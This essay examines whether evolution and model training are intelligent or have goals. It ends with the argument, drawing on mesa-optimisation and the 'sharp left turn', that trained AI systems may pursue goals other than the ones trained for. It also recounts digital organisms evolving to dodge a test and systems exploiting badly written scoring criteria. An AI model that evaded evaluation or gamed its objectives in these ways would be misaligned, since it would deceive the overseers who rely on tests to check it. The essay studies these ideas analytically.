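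Natural selection passes the test of breadth, since it has produced hives, dams and sonar. But it is inefficient, and Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards because engineers use vastly less time and material. His formula therefore gives it a low score, though not zero. Gradient descent is also broad, because engineers use it to train models on text, pictures and protein shapes. It should score higher than natural selection because it doesn't waste most of its steps on useless changes.

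On Yudkowsky's definition, natural selection isn't intelligent when it produces a cycle like the one among male side-blotched lizards. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates from yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak matings in the large territories of the orange ones. Each of the three kinds becomes common in turn, so no ranking puts one above the others, and Yudkowsky accepts that we can't describe such a cycle as optimisation.

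### The case for calling evolution intelligent

Watson has made the case for "intelligent" in public, drawing on his group's work on gene networks. *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2015), a news release from the University of Southampton, presents an argument with this structure:

1. Gradual adjustment is enough for a learning system, such as a neural network, to behave intelligently.
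2. Evolution by natural selection also works by gradual adjustment, and it learns from experience as those systems do.
3. Therefore evolution can show some of the same intelligent behaviour.

The first premise is true of some learning systems but not all. Gradual adjustment can produce a network that holds a conversation, but it also produced the one-parameter model whose *w* ended up near 3, which nobody would call intelligent. Being a learning system is therefore not enough to make evolution intelligent, and we need to know which abilities it shares with the impressive learning systems.

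Simulations of gene networks support the second premise, and so does Feldman's proof that evolution in Valiant's model is a form of learning. But the proof also shows that this form of learning is restricted, so we can't assume that evolution has an ability just because some neural network has it.

According to the news release, anticipation is a key feature of intelligence, and evolution has the potential to anticipate what future environments will require because evolving systems can learn from the past. But anticipation need not involve thinking about the future. A warbler that flies south in August behaves in a way that suits the coming winter, whether or not it has any idea of winter, while a person who buys a coat in a summer sale is thinking about the cold. Learning from past environments can explain the warbler's kind of anticipation, but it doesn't show that evolution thinks ahead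 as the shopper does.

In *Intelligent design without a creator?*, Watson (2017) suggests that intelligence is sometimes just approaching a problem with the right building blocks. The intelligent part, he says, is not explicit "thinking ahead". Suppose you have to cover a picture by folding the sheet of paper it is on. If you fold triangles, each fold can cover more of the picture until you finish, but if you fold long thin rectangles, you will never finish.

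Watson's biological example is an animal's limbs. If earlier selection has linked them, like the wings of the imaginary insect, a single mutation can lengthen them all, so no generation has uneven legs. He concludes that evolution has "got smarter" with experience.

This is a reasonable but modest meaning of the word, and it applies to the lineage of animals better than to natural selection. Selection works the same way whether or not a population's limbs are linked, since variants that reproduce more become more common in either case. The link changes only how the embryos develop. Similarly, engineers can often teach a pretrained language model a new task with far fewer examples than a randomly initialised network would need, but gradient descent works the same way on both.

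Watson also suggests that when a structure such as an eye can be reached by small steps, we might credit evolution with finding building blocks that make the problem easy. To support this in a particular case, a biologist would have to show that past selection shaped the blocks in a way that made new forms easier to reach. Some blocks were available for other reasons. For example, several of the transparent proteins in animal lenses also work as enzymes elsewhere in the body.

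### The case against, and how slowly a mutation spreads

One argument against calling evolution intelligent is that natural selection can't favour a part for its future usefulness. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, describes a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can make one part because she plans to add another that will need it, and she can change several parts together and learn from a single test.

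Unlike natural selection, a designer can also try out ideas in a model without building them. Ashby called this searching in a model. The astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used pencil and paper to work out where an unseen planet must be to explain the odd movements of Uranus. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune within months, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

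A lack of foresight doesn't rule out every kind of intelligence, though. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance, without planning anything, and we would still call her intelligent. Critics therefore also point to how slowly natural selection works and how many organisms die in the process.

Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 3% more offspring than non-carriers. By Haldane's rule, a single new copy has about a 2 × 0.03 = 6% chance of spreading. The rule is an approximation for small advantages and large populations. A reader's comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a fuller formula, (1 − e<sup>−2*s*</sup>) ÷ (1 − e<sup>−4*Ns*</sup>), where *s* is the advantage and *N* is the population size. For a population of 100,000, it gives 5.8%.

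If the mutation does spread, we can estimate how long it takes:

1. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation.
2. In a population of 100,000, the ratio starts at about 1 to 100,000 and has to reach about 100,000 to 1, a ten-billion-fold increase.
3. With a small advantage *s*, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. Here that is 2 × 11.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 770 generations.

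In people, with 25 years to a generation, the mutation takes about 19,000 years. In bacteria that divide every half hour, it takes 16 days. A larger population makes only a small difference. With 500,000 members, the mutation takes 875 generations. A smaller advantage matters much more. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, it takes 2,763 generations.

Spreading a gene variant from one copy in 100,000 to all of them takes nearly 77 million lives. By Ashby's measure, this is a selection of about 17 bits, slightly more than his secretary made by looking up a telephone number.

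Adaptations with several parts are even harder to evolve. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. When only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has about one chance in a thousand of spreading, so A usually has to become common first.

These estimates are for one mutation at a time, starting from a single copy, which makes evolution look slower than it often is. Many mutations can spread at once, and sex can combine them in the same animal. A variant may also already be fairly common when the environment changes. With a 3% advantage, it can go from 10% of the population to 90% in about 150 generations.

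Gradient descent makes far more use of each test than evolution does. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A mutation's success or failure is similarly poor feedback, since it doesn't indicate which other change would have been better. In pretraining, each step calculates how a small change to every parameter would affect the model's error. Even so, a large language model needs thousands of times more words than a child hears.

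Natural selection's slowness is a good reason to score it low on Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence. Slowness doesn't affect whether it meets Ashby's definition, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include the amount of computation used.

### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett says that evolution produces "competence without comprehension". Something is competent if it does a job well, and it comprehends if it understands why its method works. We send children to school on the assumption that understanding comes first and ability follows. Dennett thought the order was reversed in nature, where understanding developed late, out of many simpler abilities.

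Daniel Dennett liked to quote Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who wrote in 1868 that if Darwin was right, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett thought it was exactly what Darwin had discovered. Dennett credited Turing with a similar discovery about arithmetic, since a computer can add correctly without knowing what a number is.

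Natural selection produced bats with excellent sonar, and nobody had to understand sonar for this to happen. Gradient descent needn't involve any understanding either. How much a trained model understands is a separate question. Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees, so he wouldn't have expected a yes or no answer.

Biologists credit the chemist Leslie Orgel with the saying "Evolution is cleverer than you are", known as Orgel's second rule. They use it to answer colleagues who say that something couldn't have evolved, or has no function, because they can't think of how or why. Bacterial resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin is a good example. The drug attaches to the material from which bacteria build their cell walls, and doctors saw almost no resistance for decades after they began using it in the 1950s. Then, in the 1980s, hospitals found bacteria that built their walls from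 a slightly different material, to which the drug attaches poorly.

The rule that evolution is cleverer than we are is good advice about prediction, because billions of bacteria can include a variant that nobody thought of. But it doesn't show that anything worked out the chemistry, and it can encourage the mistake that Gould and Lewontin described, of assuming that every trait has a use. The human chin may have a use that we haven't noticed, which is a reason to keep looking, but the rule isn't evidence that it has one.

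### Clever solutions or badly written criteria?

Researchers who evolve programs and robots on computers often get results they didn't expect. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In a typical experiment, a researcher defines a measure of fitness, and a computer repeatedly copies and mutates the candidates that score best.

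- Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move across the ground, and scored them on speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that simply fell over, gaining speed on the way down.
- A program for repairing software worked on a faulty sorting routine. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The "repaired" routine returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.
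- Students in a university class entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network produced by simulated evolution, won by playing absurdly distant moves, because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board and crashed.
- Antoine Cully and his colleagues evolved a range of walking styles for a six-legged robot and sorted them by how long each foot touched the ground. They expected to find none in which no foot ever did. The computer found one in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

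One way to tell whether a solution is clever or only exploits a badly written criterion is to ask whether the researchers could use it for the job they had in mind. They had no use for a tower that falls over or a sorting routine that throws away the numbers. But Cully's group wanted a variety of gaits so that a damaged robot could find one that still worked, and a robot with damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows.

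Similar searches produced all of these results, with higher-scoring copies replacing lower-scoring ones. Whether we call a result clever or cheating depends on how well the score matched what the researcher wanted. The falling towers and the elbow-walking gait are therefore not evidence of cunning or insight.

Some results look much more like deception. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent, but the population's copying rate went up anyway. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, as if playing dead. Mutants that happened to stop in response to those inputs escaped removal and their descendants took over, so no organism needed to know about the test.

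In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson ran an experiment on a physical chip instead of in a simulation. A computer could rewire the chip by sending it a string of bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 block of the chip's cells, whose wiring took 1,800 bits to describe, and started with 50 random strings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock, the regular signal that digital circuits normally use to measure time. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played the tones and scored the output. It then produced the next generation from these strings, favouring those with higher scores.

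After a few thousand generations the circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly. Only about a third of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. It apparently relied on physical effects that digital designers try to avoid. It also became unreliable outside a temperature range of about 10 degrees and worked less well on another part of the same chip.

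An engineer would probably never have thought of this circuit, and it used remarkably few parts. But Thompson had tested every candidate in one place on one chip, at roughly one temperature, so his test did not penalise circuits that depended on those conditions. The conditions were too narrow for evolving a circuit that anyone would want to manufacture, but they also allowed the unusual design to evolve. In later work, he and Paul Layzell tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures and evolved a more robust circuit.

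### Mind, experience and moral standing

None of the definitions above supports the common assumption that something intelligent has a mind, can feel things and deserves moral consideration. Ashby's definition applies to a sieve. Legg and Hutter's formula contains actions, observations and reward numbers, and Yudkowsky's definition requires only outcomes, a ranking of them and a measure of the resources used. Turing wrote that his definitions of reward and punishment do "not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

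The definitions don't rule out experience either, since people also meet them. Anyone who thinks that natural selection or gradient descent has experiences needs a separate argument, such as evidence that experience always comes with a certain kind of organisation. Yudkowsky chose the term "optimization process" partly to cover cases with no single optimiser, such as the building of a nuclear power plant, which takes a whole economy and a history of science. An economy can achieve things that none of its members could, but that is no reason to think it has feelings of its own.

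Moral standing doesn't follow from competence. A navigation app can plan a route across a city and a newborn baby can't, but the baby can suffer, and the app's ability to find a route is no reason to think that it can too. Similarly, natural selection doesn't suffer when an old elephant starves, although the elephant does.

The evidence for calling natural selection intelligent shows only that populations can adapt and retain useful patterns. It doesn't show that the process has a mind that understands anything, which "intelligent" can also mean. It would be a mistake to establish intelligence in Ashby's or Watson's sense and then draw conclusions that require such a mind.

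Yudkowsky points out that an AI able to steer events towards a bad outcome would be just as dangerous whatever we called it, so it would be the opposite mistake to think that a system can't do much harm if it isn't "really" intelligent. Calling the process that trained such an AI intelligent or stupid doesn't settle whether the AI has experiences, because that is a question about the trained model.

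## Whether natural selection has a goal, and what its products are selected for

Natural selection has no *represented goal*, which is an aim encoded inside a system that the system uses to choose what to do. It could still have an *as-if goal*, which is an aim that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts the outcome, as when we say that water wants to run downhill. People similarly say that evolution wants animals to reproduce, or that training wants a low loss. The obvious candidate for natural selection's as-if goal is fitness, which many textbooks on animal behaviour assume that selection maximises.

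### Fisher's theorem and a population that gets worse

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". It equates the rate at which a population's fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness, which is how much fitness varies because of inherited differences. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection never lowers average fitness.

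But selection can lower it, as a well-known game shows. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, animals meet at random, and offspring behave as their parents did. If 90% of the population cooperates, the expected numbers of offspring are:

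- for a cooperator, (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 0) = 2.7
- for a defector, (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 1) = 4.6
- on average, (0.9 × 2.7) + (0.1 × 4.6) = 2.89

In the next generation, defectors make up about 16% of the population instead of 10%, and the average falls to 2.82. Defectors do better than cooperators in any mixture of the two, so selection continues until only defectors remain and the average is 1.

In 1972 George Price, who also devised the Price equation, proposed that Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* gives an exact way to split the change in two, which we can apply to the first generation of the example:

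1. The shares change while each type's fitness stays the same. With 84% cooperators at 2.7 and 16% defectors at 4.6, the average would rise from 2.89 to about 3.00.
2. The fitnesses then change, because every animal now meets more defectors. Cooperators drop to 2.52 and defectors to 4.36, which brings the average down to 2.82.

Fisher's theorem concerns only the first part. When offspring are exact copies of their parents, this part equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, here 0.325 ÷ 2.89, or about 0.11. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) gives a short proof for populations that change continuously.

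Biologists and philosophers disagree about what the first part means. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that it is the part due to natural selection, and that Fisher was right to attribute the rest to "deterioration of the environment". In his example, which has the same structure as the dilemma, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours and become more common, and then everyone suffers from having selfish neighbours. He thinks falling average fitness refutes only the idea that adaptations exist for the good of the species.

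Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects that selection often causes the second part too. In the dilemma, selection made the animals' surroundings worse by making defectors more common. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that the environment can't stay constant in cases like this one, because selection changes it. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as a proposal for how to define "fitness" and "due to natural selection". If that is right, the dispute is partly about words, since both sides would calculate the same fall from 2.89 to 1.

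High average fitness is therefore not an as-if goal of natural selection in general, because selection lowers average fitness in the dilemma. Average fitness can fall even when each genotype's fitness is constant. Birch describes models with two or more genes in which sex lowers average fitness by breaking up combinations of genes that worked well together.

### Animals as if they were maximising

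We get better predictions if we ascribe to each animal the goal of leaving as many offspring as possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, an animal leaves more offspring by defecting, whether the other animal cooperates or defects. An animal with this goal would therefore defect, and defection does evolve.

The biologist Alan Grafen calls this the "individual as maximising agent" analogy, and has tried to give it a mathematical basis. His proofs connect the Price equation to the mathematics that economists use for a person choosing the best available option. They involve two conditions. There is *scope for selection* if some inherited quantity, real or hypothetical, would change on average in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if some available trait would spread if an animal had it. Grafen proved four links:

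- If every animal has the best available trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all the animals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If some do better than others, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to how closely the gene goes with fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every animal has the best available trait.

His first proofs left out social interactions. A later version includes them and uses inclusive fitness instead of the number of offspring. Both versions assume that there is no mutation and that a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is.

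Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they justify saying that selection maximises fitness. Biologists want to know whether animals will have the best available traits once evolution settles down, and he gives two cases in which one of these conditions holds without the other. In one, a single copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, the population settles at a stable mixture in which some people have no copies and some have two, so not everyone has the best combination.

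The other case is imaginary. Every member of a population has one copy of each of two gene variants, and this combination is the fittest. Everyone has the best available trait, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But a quarter of the offspring inherit two copies of the first variant and a quarter inherit two copies of the second, so the population is no longer at the optimum after one generation.

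Grafen had drawn attention to such cases himself. They are consistent with his links, but they show that we can't use the links to predict where a population will settle. The links also hold for populations that never settle, such as the lizards with three throat colours.

The theorist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell mixture might be a temporary stop, if a mutation gave protection against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease. Whether that happens depends on which mutations arise and how long malaria remains common. Birch therefore recommends looking for the conditions under which selection produces the best available trait. If an animal's trait is close to the best, we can infer that such conditions probably held in its past and then look for evidence of them.

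Grafen has since adopted Birch's view that inclusive fitness is useful even though nobody can prove that selection always maximises it. He and Samuel Levin defend this view in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the approximation is justified when selection acts on tiny differences, which is how complex adaptations probably arise. So maximising inclusive fitness is a better as-if goal for a bat whose sonar improved in many small steps than for a human population with the sickle-cell gene.

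### Where a rational choice and evolution differ

In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober examined what he called the *heuristic of personification*. People who use it predict which of several traits will evolve by asking which one a rational agent who wanted to maximise fitness would choose.

The heuristic works in the prisoner's dilemma when animals meet at random. Defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). A rational agent following the *dominance principle* takes an option that is better in every case, so it defects, and defection also evolves.

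But suppose that animals tend to meet their own type, perhaps because relatives live near each other. Say half the population are cooperators and half are defectors, and each animal meets its own type 80% of the time. Cooperators then have (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 0) = 2.4 offspring on average, and defectors have (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8. If animals keep meeting their own type this much more often than chance, cooperators take over.

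Cooperators do well here because of who their partners are, but an individual's choice of move doesn't change whom she has met. A rational agent who follows the dominance principle therefore still defects, because defecting gives her a higher payoff against either kind of partner. So the heuristic predicts defection in a case where cooperation evolves.

Sober's conclusion depends on the dominance principle, which some decision theorists reject. On another view, the agent should treat her choice as evidence about her partner's. If she cooperates, her partner probably will too, so she should compare 2.4 with 1.8 and cooperate. That would save the heuristic, but a biologist would have to settle a dispute about rational choice before using it, and it is easier to work out how often each type meets its own kind.

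### Is the organism the agent, or is selection?

In his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two ways of applying the idea of an agent to evolution. We can treat an evolved organism as if it were an agent, so that a cactus has the goal of surviving and grows spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. Or we can treat natural selection as the agent, with organisms as its products. According to Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha thinks the first is often justified, but the second tends to go too far and cause confusion.

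Okasha accepts the first only where the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its own fitness. Some flowering plants lack this unity. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, usually pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. These genes benefit if the plant puts the resources it saves into seeds, but most of its other genes can no longer be passed on through pollen. Okasha concludes that we can treat the lack of pollen as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

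Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so a plant might be one too, even if a few of its genes work against the rest. He also doubts that such conflicts force us to treat genes as the agents. In red fire ants, workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. We could describe this as a gene getting rid of its rival, or as ants attacking queens. Both descriptions predict that those queens will be killed, so successful prediction alone can't establish whether the gene or the ants are the agents.

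Okasha doubts the second way because there is no general proof that selection maximises fitness. He thinks biologists must justify claims about adaptation with evidence from particular cases. In the dilemma, we can treat each defector as an agent that seeks more offspring than it would get by cooperating. But if selection were an agent choosing for the population, we would have to say it preferred an average of 1 to 2.89.

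*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* separates two roles of the word "fitness". Fitness can describe the mechanism by which traits spread, or it can be a goal that explains how the parts of an organism work together. That goal belongs to the organism, and knowing how the mechanism works doesn't show that the mechanism has a goal too. Saying that selection's goal is for the types that leave more offspring to become more common confuses the two roles. Those types always become more common when offspring resemble their parents, so the statement can't be used to predict which type will leave more.

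### Selection for and selection of

An organism that looks like an agent also has traits that do nothing for it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped. Most of us would say hearts evolved to pump rather than to thump, and Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) uses a child's toy to explain why.

The toy is a tube containing balls of different sizes. Shelves divide the tube into levels, and the holes in the shelves get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. The smallest balls are all green, and no others are. There is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because size is what gets them through the holes. A large ball painted green would still get stuck, and a small one painted red would still fall through.

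The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection can't support this distinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Biologists explain a trait by claiming that there was selection for it.
2. Traits often come together. If every animal with one trait also has another, both go equally well with reproductive success.
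3. A breeder can select for one of the two because she can think about it without thinking about the other, but natural selection has no mind.
4. Without a mind, only a general law that one of the traits leads to success could separate them. There are no such laws, because a trait that helps in one place does harm in another.
5. Therefore there is no fact about which trait selection was for, and the explanation fails.

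The usual reply is that causes can separate the two traits without a mind or a general law. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made this reply in a review of the book. The toy has no thoughts about size, but a ball's size, not its colour, determines whether it fits through the holes. Fodor had asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. We can answer by considering a green forest, where a white bear would have been easy to see. Matching their surroundings helped the bears, and we can conclude this without a law about white animals everywhere.

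This reply works against the general argument, but it doesn't always pick out one description of what was selected for. Frogs snap at small dark things that move, including pellets that a researcher flicks past them. In a pond, most such things are insects. Did selection favour frogs for snapping at insects, or for snapping at small dark things that move? The dark shape triggers the snap, and the insect is food, which helps the frog reproduce, so both are part of the causal explanation. Selection, unlike a designer, can't have had one of these descriptions in mind, so once we know what each cause did, there may be nothing more to find out.

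### What did training select for?

The same problem arises in training. Suppose developers train a model to recognise ripe tomatoes, using photographs in which all the ripe tomatoes and none of the unripe ones are on blue trays. The developers want the model to use the colour of the fruit, but a model that uses the colour of the tray also classifies every photograph correctly, so its loss is just as low.

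To apply Sober's distinction, we should ask which property of the model caused its low loss. If its parameters respond to the tray, training kept them because that response gave right answers. A run with different random starting parameters might produce a model that responds to redness instead. The photographs and the loss are the same in both runs, so we can't tell from them alone which kind of model we have, but we can find out by showing it a ripe tomato on a white tray.

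In reinforcement learning, we can also ask which feature of an output causes the reward. Suppose the language model answers that human raters reward highly are usually both correct and confident. To find out which feature the raters are rewarding, we could show them confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones. If they prefer the confident wrong answers, training has been favouring confidence, even if the developers asked the raters to reward correctness. If long answers usually sounded confident in training, the model might have learned to write long answers.

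"What was the model trained for?" can be a question about what the developers wanted, what the raters rewarded, or what the model learned to do. Knowing what the developers wanted answers only the first, because the other two are questions about causes.

### Functions that come from history

If hearts evolved because they pump, we can say a heart's function is to pump, even when a particular heart is too damaged to pump. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This definition excludes the heart's thumping, but it also counts some effects that aren't functions. Suppose a gas hose leaks, and the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak is still there because it poisons people, but poisoning people isn't its function.

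In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan tied functions to copying. On her account, a heart has the function of pumping because it descends from earlier hearts that helped produce more hearts by pumping. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned people, so poisoning people isn't its function. Nicholas Shea later argued that learning from feedback can also create functions, because it too keeps features that have certain effects. By this standard, the parts of a trained network can have functions that no engineer wrote down.

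Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart's function is to pump blood, but a heart isn't an agent that tries to pump. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses this distinction to compare two kinds of trained system.

AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives an image, gives an answer, and then gets the correct label. Its answer has no effect on which image comes next. Butlin thinks AlexNet has the function of classifying images but no goals.

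His other example, DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. What it does now affects what it sees next, so it can learn to do something that pays off only later. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and after each action it corrects that estimate in proportion to

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

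where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose picking up a key scores nothing but lets the player open a door, which scores 10 and ends the game. Suppose also that *γ* is 0.9, both estimates start at 0, and the system corrects half of the error each time.

1. In the first game, picking up the key produces no error. Opening the door produces an error of 10, so the estimate for the door rises to 5.
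2. In the second game, picking up the key leads to a state worth 5, so the error is 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 0 = 4.5. The estimate for the key rises to 2.25.

The system now has a reason to pick up the key, although picking it up has never earned a point. Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*. On his account, a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to reward over a series of interactions. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify, since its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

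A language model that has only been pretrained doesn't qualify either. When it generates text, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, but during pretraining its predictions never affected the text that came next. A model that developers then train by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as fixing a program over many steps and rerunning its tests, appears to meet his condition.

Natural selection doesn't seem to meet this condition, since it can't favour a variant because it will be useful later. By Butlin's standard, then, a population's members can have parts with functions, and an animal that learns can have goals, but the population has no goals.

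On Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on its past. Suppose engineers used correct labels to train a second network to copy every move DQN makes. DQN would have goals and the copy would not, even if they played identically. This may be a sensible way to attribute the moves to a learning history, but it doesn't help predict what the copy will do.

Butlin also makes clear that his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. DQN and R-Max, another method he discusses, both have goals in his sense, but only R-Max has foresight. DQN picks up the key because its estimates carry information from earlier games, and it doesn't need to represent the open door. R-Max learns which state follows each action and looks several steps ahead before it chooses.

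### Does a history of selection create meaning?

Some philosophers think such a history can also explain what a system's internal states mean. Fred Dretske described a bird that learns to eat red pellets. One state of its visual system correlates with red pellets. Because pecking in that state brings food, learning connects the state to pecking. Dretske held that the state then represents red pellets, because the bird has come to use it as a sign of them.

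AlexNet seems to pass the same test. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity inside it, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda". But if every panda in the training pictures was next to bamboo, the pattern could mean "panda", "bamboo" or "panda next to bamboo". We can show the network bamboo without a panda to test whether bamboo alone produces the pattern. If it does, we still have to decide whether the network has mistaken bamboo for a panda or correctly detected bamboo.

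Selection history helps here because it provides a standard of success. The pattern survived training because it led to answers that matched the labels, and the labels were about pandas, so its response to bamboo is arguably a mistake. For the frog, the standard is whether the tongue catches food. But Dretske could appeal to what the state reliably indicates and Millikan to what the frog needs, and these can give the same state different meanings.

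A history of selection can therefore give an internal state a function without settling exactly what it means. It can also give a function to something that means nothing, such as a heart. On all of these accounts, a state has meaning only if other parts of the system use it as a sign of something. We have to study how the system works to establish whether they do.

### A squirrel and its nuts

A process's as-if goal, a behaviour's function and an animal's own goal can be very different, as nut-burying in squirrels shows. Genes that lead squirrels to bury nuts have spread, so we may say that selection acts as if it wanted squirrels that bury nuts to have more descendants. The function of burying nuts is to provide food in winter. But young squirrels raised indoors, which have never seen a winter, will scratch at a bare floor and move their paws as if covering a nut with soil. A squirrel may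 aim to get the nut out of sight, or may have no aim beyond the next movement. It need not represent winter, let alone descendants, to behave this way. People who use contraception can represent both and still aim at something else.

We can read the as-if goal of a model's training from the loss or the reward. To find the function of a part of the model, we need to know which of its effects caused training to keep it. Neither the as-if goal nor the function of a part is enough to show whether the model represents a goal. That takes evidence from inside the model, such as the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a planned rhyme and the model wrote a different line. The goal they found lasted for one line of verse. Finding one that guides a model across many tasks would take the same kind of evidence on a much larger scale.

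## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI systems

People who use contraception show that selection for reproduction can produce minds that want something else. Some AI researchers think training could do the same, so that a system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something other than helping. Their argument runs:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
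2. People do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness. For example, they use contraception and seek out sweet foods that harm them.
3. Training resembles natural selection, because both favour whatever does well on a criterion without checking what it aims at.
4. Therefore a trained system need not aim at whatever its training favoured.

Sweet foods show how a mismatch can stay hidden. When sugar was scarce, someone who liked sweetness ate much the same things as someone who wanted energy. Now that shops sell calorie-free sweetener, the two would choose differently.

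The conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a mismatch is possible, which a single example is enough to show. The strong form is that we should expect a mismatch. Human evolution is only one case, so it can't show how often mismatches occur, just as one collapsed bridge can't show how often bridges collapse.

### How the argument developed

The argument's basic terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent searches for good parameter values, so they call it the *base optimiser*. If the model it finds is also an optimiser,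 they call the model a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". The mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the base optimiser's.

Suppose training rewards an AI for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. As with the tomatoes on blue trays, an AI that seeks doors and an AI that seeks red things do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the second AI would competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

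Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an illustration, with selection as the base optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers. They said in a footnote that they didn't expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offered it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that a mismatch between the objectives of the two optimisers can happen.

The paper's main arguments don't depend on evolution. One of them explains why training might produce an optimiser at all. Suppose training can apply *P* bits of optimisation, and the model will face *N* situations that each need a different response. Training can spend its bits on preparing a response to each situation, or it can build a model that searches for a response when a situation arises. If it costs *f*(*x*) bits to build a model that can apply *x* bits of search, each situation gets

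(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 10 situations, a model that does no searching gets 1,000 bits for each, and the best amount of search raises this only to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, a model that does no searching gets 10 bits for each, while one that relies entirely on search gets 100. This toy calculation assumes that building a searcher takes the same number of bits however varied the situations are, but it gives a reason to expect goal-directed search in systems that must handle many unfamiliar tasks.

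In 2022 Nate Soares drew on human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, he wrote, they didn't start eating and mating to increase it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

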